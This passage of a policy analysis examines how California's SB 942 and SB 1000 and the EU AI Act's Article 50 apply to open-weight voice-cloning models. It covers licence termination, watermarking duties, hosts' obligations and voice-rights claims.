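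This could make it harder for users who dislike the wrapper in the example bundle to download Alibaba's original instead, which the bundle's developer can't prevent herself. A host that knew the original added no disclosure would have to stop offering it. People who already had the original could still share it under the Apache licence, at least among themselves, and hosts beyond the reach of California's courts could keep offering it.

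Whether a speech model complies depends largely on what counts as the "system". A file of weights usually can't mark audio by itself, so nearly every speech model would fail if hosts had to judge the weights alone. It makes more sense to judge the weights together with the program in the same release. Even then, a volunteer who converts the weights to another format and uploads only the converted file has published something that adds no disclosure to the audio.

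The host must also know about the problem. The Build predicts that hosts' lawyers will prefer filters, geographic blocks or a declaration from each uploader over checking each model. A declaration would not stop a dishonest uploader, and a geographic block would also shut out hobbyists who had never heard of the law. The size of a host's penalty is also uncertain, because the rule for counting each day separately lists providers, large platforms and makers of recording devices but does not mention hosts.

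### The dispute over SB 1000

In 2026 Senator Josh Becker proposed removing the million-user threshold. Under that change, a student who uploaded a fine-tune of Chatterbox would have the same basic duties as Google, and the conflict with irrevocable licences would affect far more than a dozen publishers.

The June version of Becker's SB 1000 kept the duty to end licences. A provider's licence had to require that the system remain compliant and allow the provider to terminate the authorisation of a licensee who broke this term. The provider had to terminate within 72 hours of learning that an "identifiable" licensee had broken it, but did not have to monitor anyone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) presents the new wording as an effort to fit "common licensing practices".

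GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs opposed a duty to revoke licences in a joint letter that month. According to GitHub's summary, developers can rely on open-source work because the licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and a duty to revoke them would create uncertainty throughout the supply chain. The coalition also thought revocation unnecessary because the Act already covers developers who modify and deploy a system. It asked California to let publishers inform downstream users through documentation instead.

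The point about direct coverage applies well to people who publish a stripped model, since without the threshold they are covered providers themselves. It applies less well to a call centre that strips a model and runs it on its own server. The call centre isn't a covered provider, because the public hears its speech but has no access to its system.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends open-source licences, replied on 3 July in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (Kühn, 2026), dismissing the coalition's argument as "sophistry". He pointed out that GitHub had not named any system whose distribution the law would prevent, and he argued that none of the generative systems in wide use is open source anyway. The second point may be fair for the chatbots he had in mind, but it fits speech models poorly, because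 only the stricter definition of open source would exclude Kokoro and many models like it.

Kühn also argued that the licences can accommodate the law. Permissive licences such as MIT let a redistributor add terms, so a company could publish an MIT-licensed model with an extra clause that satisfies California's law. For the GPL, he relied on a clause that requires anyone who can't meet both the licence and another legal obligation to stop distributing the program.

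He is right that neither licence forces anyone to break California law. But under his approach, developers would have to stop using permissive licences in their standard form and might have to stop distributing anything under the GPL, which is close to what the coalition feared. An extra clause also wouldn't help the developer of the example bundle much, since it couldn't cover Alibaba's weights.

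In August, WITNESS (2026), a civil society group that helps people record and verify evidence, wrote to Becker to defend terminating licences. It argued that once a licensee has removed the disclosures, ending the licence is the only way to stop it from operating without them. It also argued that if licensees face no consequences, the public will see marked and unmarked AI content side by side and learn to distrust the marks. The concern is reasonable, but termination matters mainly to companies that care whether they have a licence. It does little to others who hold the weights, because the files still work.

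The Build took a different view, writing in August that someone who publishes weights under a permissive licence has "no licensees in the relevant sense" and therefore no one whose licence they could terminate. The wording of Apache 2.0 doesn't support this, because it grants rights to each person who receives the work. The advice makes more sense in practice, since a publisher seldom knows who has downloaded its model and the draft didn't require it to find out. But some licensees are easy to identify. The BanglaBox team put their names on their version of Chatterbox, so Resemble AI would have known whom to contact if they had removed the watermark.

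### What the enacted text settles

SB 1000 became law and took effect on 30 September 2026. The news organisation CalMatters (2026) publishes the final text, which differs from the August draft on the most disputed point.

| Subject | SB 942 as passed in 2024 | SB 1000, August draft | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Those with over 1 million monthly users | No threshold | No threshold |
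| Licence terms | Licensee must keep the disclosure working | Licensee must stay compliant; provider may terminate | None required, but the provider must tell licensees their duties |
| When a provider knows of a breach | Revoke within 96 hours | Terminate an identifiable licensee within 72 hours | Terminate or notify an identifiable licensee within 72 hours |
| Licensee's duty | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it after termination | After a notice, repair the system or stop using and sharing it, and report within 96 hours |
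| Monitoring of licensees | Not mentioned | Not required | Not required |
| Technical feasibility | Limits parts of the disclosure duty | Limits the whole disclosure duty | Limits the whole disclosure duty |

The 72-hour limit, the word "identifiable", the statement on monitoring and the feasibility clause all remain. But termination is now optional, and a provider no longer has to include any particular term in its licence. Zyphra, for example, can keep plain Apache 2.0 for ZONOS2. If it learns that a named company has disabled a disclosure, it can send the company a notice. The Act itself then requires the company to repair the system or stop using it. Apache 2.0 gives permission only under copyright and patent law, so a statute can forbid a use without anyone revoking the licence.

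For Apache-licensed models, a notice is also more effective than termination. The duty to repair or stop applies to a licensee who "receives a notice", and the final text dropped the earlier rule that a terminated licensee must stop. If Zyphra announced a termination instead, the licensee would keep its irrevocable licence and have no new duty under this clause.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new process as one of notice, remediation and reporting. If a licensee doesn't report back to the provider, or reports that it has neither fixed the problem nor stopped using the model, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. In June, the trade association TechNet had complained that the bill left model developers to police everyone downstream. Developers now have to pass on what they know, and licensees answer directly to the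 state. This is a better division of work because a small publisher can report a problem but has no practical way to make a licensee delete the model.

The duty to inform licensees at the outset is harder to carry out fully, because Alibaba's licensees include people who get Qwen3-TTS from a hobbyist. Alibaba can state the California duties on its own page and in the repository, but the hobbyist may leave that statement out of their copy.

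### What remains open in California

The Build saw a more serious threat to open weights in the requirement that disclosures be very hard to remove. It argued that because users can delete the marking step, either the feasibility clause exempts open-weight models altogether or publishing them in California is illegal.

A reading between these two is more plausible. The requirement applies to removing a disclosure from a finished clip, not to changing a program so that it never adds one. The Act deals with changed programs in its rules on licensees, which would make little sense if a publisher broke the law simply by letting people make changes. On this reading, a publisher must include a disclosure by default and make it as durable as current methods allow. A court could disagree, and a hobbyist can't easily afford legal advice before uploading a fine-tuned model.

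The Act makes no exception for older models. Coqui closed in 2024, so it can no longer add a disclosure to XTTS v2 or provide a tool that checks for one. From January 2027, California may realistically be able to enforce the Act only against the sites that host the model.

Until 1 January 2029, the Act exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology. Disability Rights California warned the Assembly committee in a letter that labelling the speech of people who speak through a machine could misrepresent their own words as synthetic content and reveal a disability. A provider that falsely claims the exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation. A general cloning model such as Qwen3-TTS probably doesn't qualify, even when the user is a woman with motor neurone disease who cloned her voice before losing it.

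The exemption only postpones the privacy problem. From 2029, each latent disclosure must show whether the system was designed primarily as assistive technology. Anyone who checks the woman's voice message could then learn that she probably has a disability, which is the outcome Disability Rights California wanted to prevent.

### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* explains that the marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account its cost and the state of the art. The Act has no rule on revoking licences.

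The duty began on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies a late amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July. Under the amendment, providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). VoxCPM2 came out in April, so a provider that offered a speech system built on it before 2 August could use the extra four months. Mistral launched Voxtral 3 in October, so it had to mark the model's speech from launch.

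The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from the transparency obligations in Article 50. William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* describes such systems as "fully subject" to the article.

The distinction between a model and a system matters more to open-weight publishers. Summarising the European Commission's draft guidelines, Conventus Law explains that Article 50 applies to AI systems, while a separate article sets documentation duties for general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. Article 50 therefore probably does not cover a file of speech weights alone, but it probably does cover the example bundle, which people can install and use.

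As a result, the company best placed to train a watermark into the weights may have no duty to mark output, while a downstream developer who can only add a removable watermark does have that duty. The draft guidelines encouraged model providers to help with marking but could not create a duty that the Act leaves out. California's definition is broader because it covers any AI that can generate synthetic content, and the state's rule for hosts expressly refers to model weights.

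Unlike California's law, the EU AI Act covers providers only when they supply a system in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. The Act would cover a start-up that gives away a fine-tuned model to attract customers, but may not cover a student who shares the same file purely as a hobby.

Article 50(4) also requires professional users to disclose deepfakes, including audio that resembles a real person and would falsely appear authentic. The podcast producer who corrects a year in her guest's cloned voice should therefore tell her listeners, even though the guest agreed. The exception for personal use is narrow. In an example given by Conventus Law, the draft guidelines would not treat a deepfake of a local mayor as purely personal if it were shared on social media to criticise his policies.

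### The code of practice and open weights

The European Commission published the code of practice in June 2026 as a voluntary way to comply with Article 50. A company that signs can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU. One that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and the authorities in different countries will assess them separately. This gives a two-person company with customers in several countries a strong reason to sign.

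Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a layered approach in which signatories combine digitally signed metadata with other marking. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft suggested that open-weight publishers take the extra step of encoding the mark in the weights during training, to help downstream developers comply. The draft also recommended that providers' terms of service prohibit the removal of watermarks, a ban that the unmodified Apache 2.0 licence cannot accommodate.

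GitHub describes the EU code's approach as lighter, saying that it recognises the distinct nature of open-source development and accepts that publishers can notify downstream users of best practices in their documentation. GitHub had an interest in this reading because it wanted California to adopt the same approach. Still, asking for such notices is realistic when publishers can't control copies. Documentation doesn't replace marking by a developer who supplies a complete system, however, because the duty in Article 50 applies regardless of the code's provisions on notices.

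The European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section on marking. They include Mistral, Microsoft and Resemble AI, which have all published weights for speech models, and Black Forest Labs, which joined the letter against California's bill. Model providers can sign, although the legal duty applies only to system providers. The list doesn't include Alibaba, Zyphra, Kyutai or Fish Audio, though they may comply by other means.

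Developers who supply both markets can probably use much of the same technology. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that drafted the code's marking rules call those rules "aligned" with California's Act. They said this before SB 1000 changed the Act, but both sets of rules still favour standard formats and call for marks that are hard to remove.

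### Claims by people whose voices are cloned

Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can seek penalties under California's marking law, so someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned can't sue under it. To sue, they need another right, such as the right of publicity, which in many US states lets people object to certain uses of their identity.

Some lawmakers have extended this right to cloned voices and the tools that make them. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects every individual's voice and allows claims against anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. The federal NO FAKES bill, as introduced in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas. Its test for tools is narrower, focused on products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas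 of specifically identified people.

California's legislature passed a bill on the same subject, SB 1111, in its 2026 session. The bill clarifies that a person's voice or likeness includes certain computer-generated replicas, according to Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). The governor had not yet decided on the bill when Wiley published its summary on 4 September.

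The publisher of a general cloning model has a reasonable defence to a claim based on supplying a cloning tool, since people use such models for audiobooks, translation and replacing voices they have lost. Someone who fine-tunes the model on one singer without her permission and publishes the result as her voice has a much weaker defence. The consent gate in the example bundle may help its developer, even though users can delete it, because it is evidence that the bundle was built for authorised cloning. A person who republishes the bundle without the gate and advertises it for celebrity voices creates evidence that they meant it for unauthorised cloning.

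The Apache disclaimer doesn't bind the singer, but she would still have to prove every element of her claim, including that the developer's conduct was sufficiently connected to the harm.

### The duties around the example bundle

The table assumes that the developer offers the bundle to people in California and, as part of her business, in the EU.

| Person | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
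| The developer | Include latent disclosures, offer a free verification tool and inform licensees of their duties | Make sure that the output carries a machine-readable mark |
| The site that hosts the bundle | From 1 January 2027, don't knowingly offer a system that places no disclosures | No marking duty merely for hosting |
| A user who strips the watermark and keeps the result private | After a notice, repair the system or stop using it, and report back | No duty to restore the mark, but a duty to disclose deepfakes made professionally |
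| A user who strips the watermark and publishes the result | The duties of a covered provider | The duties of a provider, if he supplies it commercially |

A 16-bit watermark would not meet the developer's California duty by itself, because it can give unique numbers to only 65,536 clips and has no room for a date. She could put the required information in metadata and have the watermark link to a permanent page about the bundle.

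Signed metadata creates a further difficulty for software that runs offline, because C2PA records rely on a private key that only the signer should have. If the developer puts the key in the bundle, anyone can extract it and sign a false record in her name. If she keeps it on a server, users have to go online for a signature. The feasibility clause may excuse an imperfect solution, but she should be able to explain why she chose it.

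She must also provide free access to a verification tool that accepts an upload or a link. The Act lets her direct users to another organisation's tool if it can read her disclosures, which The Build describes as the bill's most important concession to small providers. This option favours common formats, since other organisations are unlikely to run a detector for a watermark she invented. A fraudster can also use a public tool to defeat the watermark, by processing a marked clip repeatedly and checking each version until the tool no longer finds the mark. The Act allows reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use, so she could restrict repeated checks of nearly identical files.

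The format also determines whether large platforms must preserve the information. CalMatters' *AB 2713* (2026) gives the text of a companion law that, from 1 January 2027, requires large platforms to detect provenance data, let users inspect it and avoid knowingly stripping it. Platforms may ignore data that doesn't fit widely adopted specifications, so one could display the developer's C2PA record but ignore her watermark. The Act's definition of a large platform excludes telecommunications services, so a fraudulent phone call would not be checked.

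One provision of SB 1000 may conflict with the other safeguards in the bundle. A covered provider may not require users to give more personal information for access to its system than is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. California's definition of personal information includes names, email addresses and voice recordings. None of these is needed for a latent disclosure under the Act, which has no express exception for fraud prevention. Read literally, the provision could prohibit requiring contact details before a download or identification to use a hosted service.

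The bundle's consent gate is easier to defend when it runs entirely on the user's computer, because the developer receives nothing. A hosted gate is harder to defend, but a fraudster can't delete it. Its operator could argue that the gate controls only the cloning function and leaves the rest of the system available, or that the speaker, not the user, provides the recording. Courts may well read the provision more narrowly, since a paid service could hardly operate without payment details. But the legislature would do better to add an exception for checks that protect a third person's voice.

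The host is in an easier position than the developer while the bundle remains complete, because it can point to the working watermark and the documentation. If someone reports a copy that lacks the marking code, the host can no longer claim ignorance, and from January it would have to remove that copy or have the uploader repair it. Someone might make the same complaint about Alibaba's original, which has far more users and which the host would be much more reluctant to remove.

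A user who strips the watermark at home has no marking duty under California law until the developer learns who he is and sends him a notice. He could then delete his altered bundle, report that he has stopped using it, and download Alibaba's weights from a site that still offers them. He would have complied with the notice and could still generate unmarked speech.
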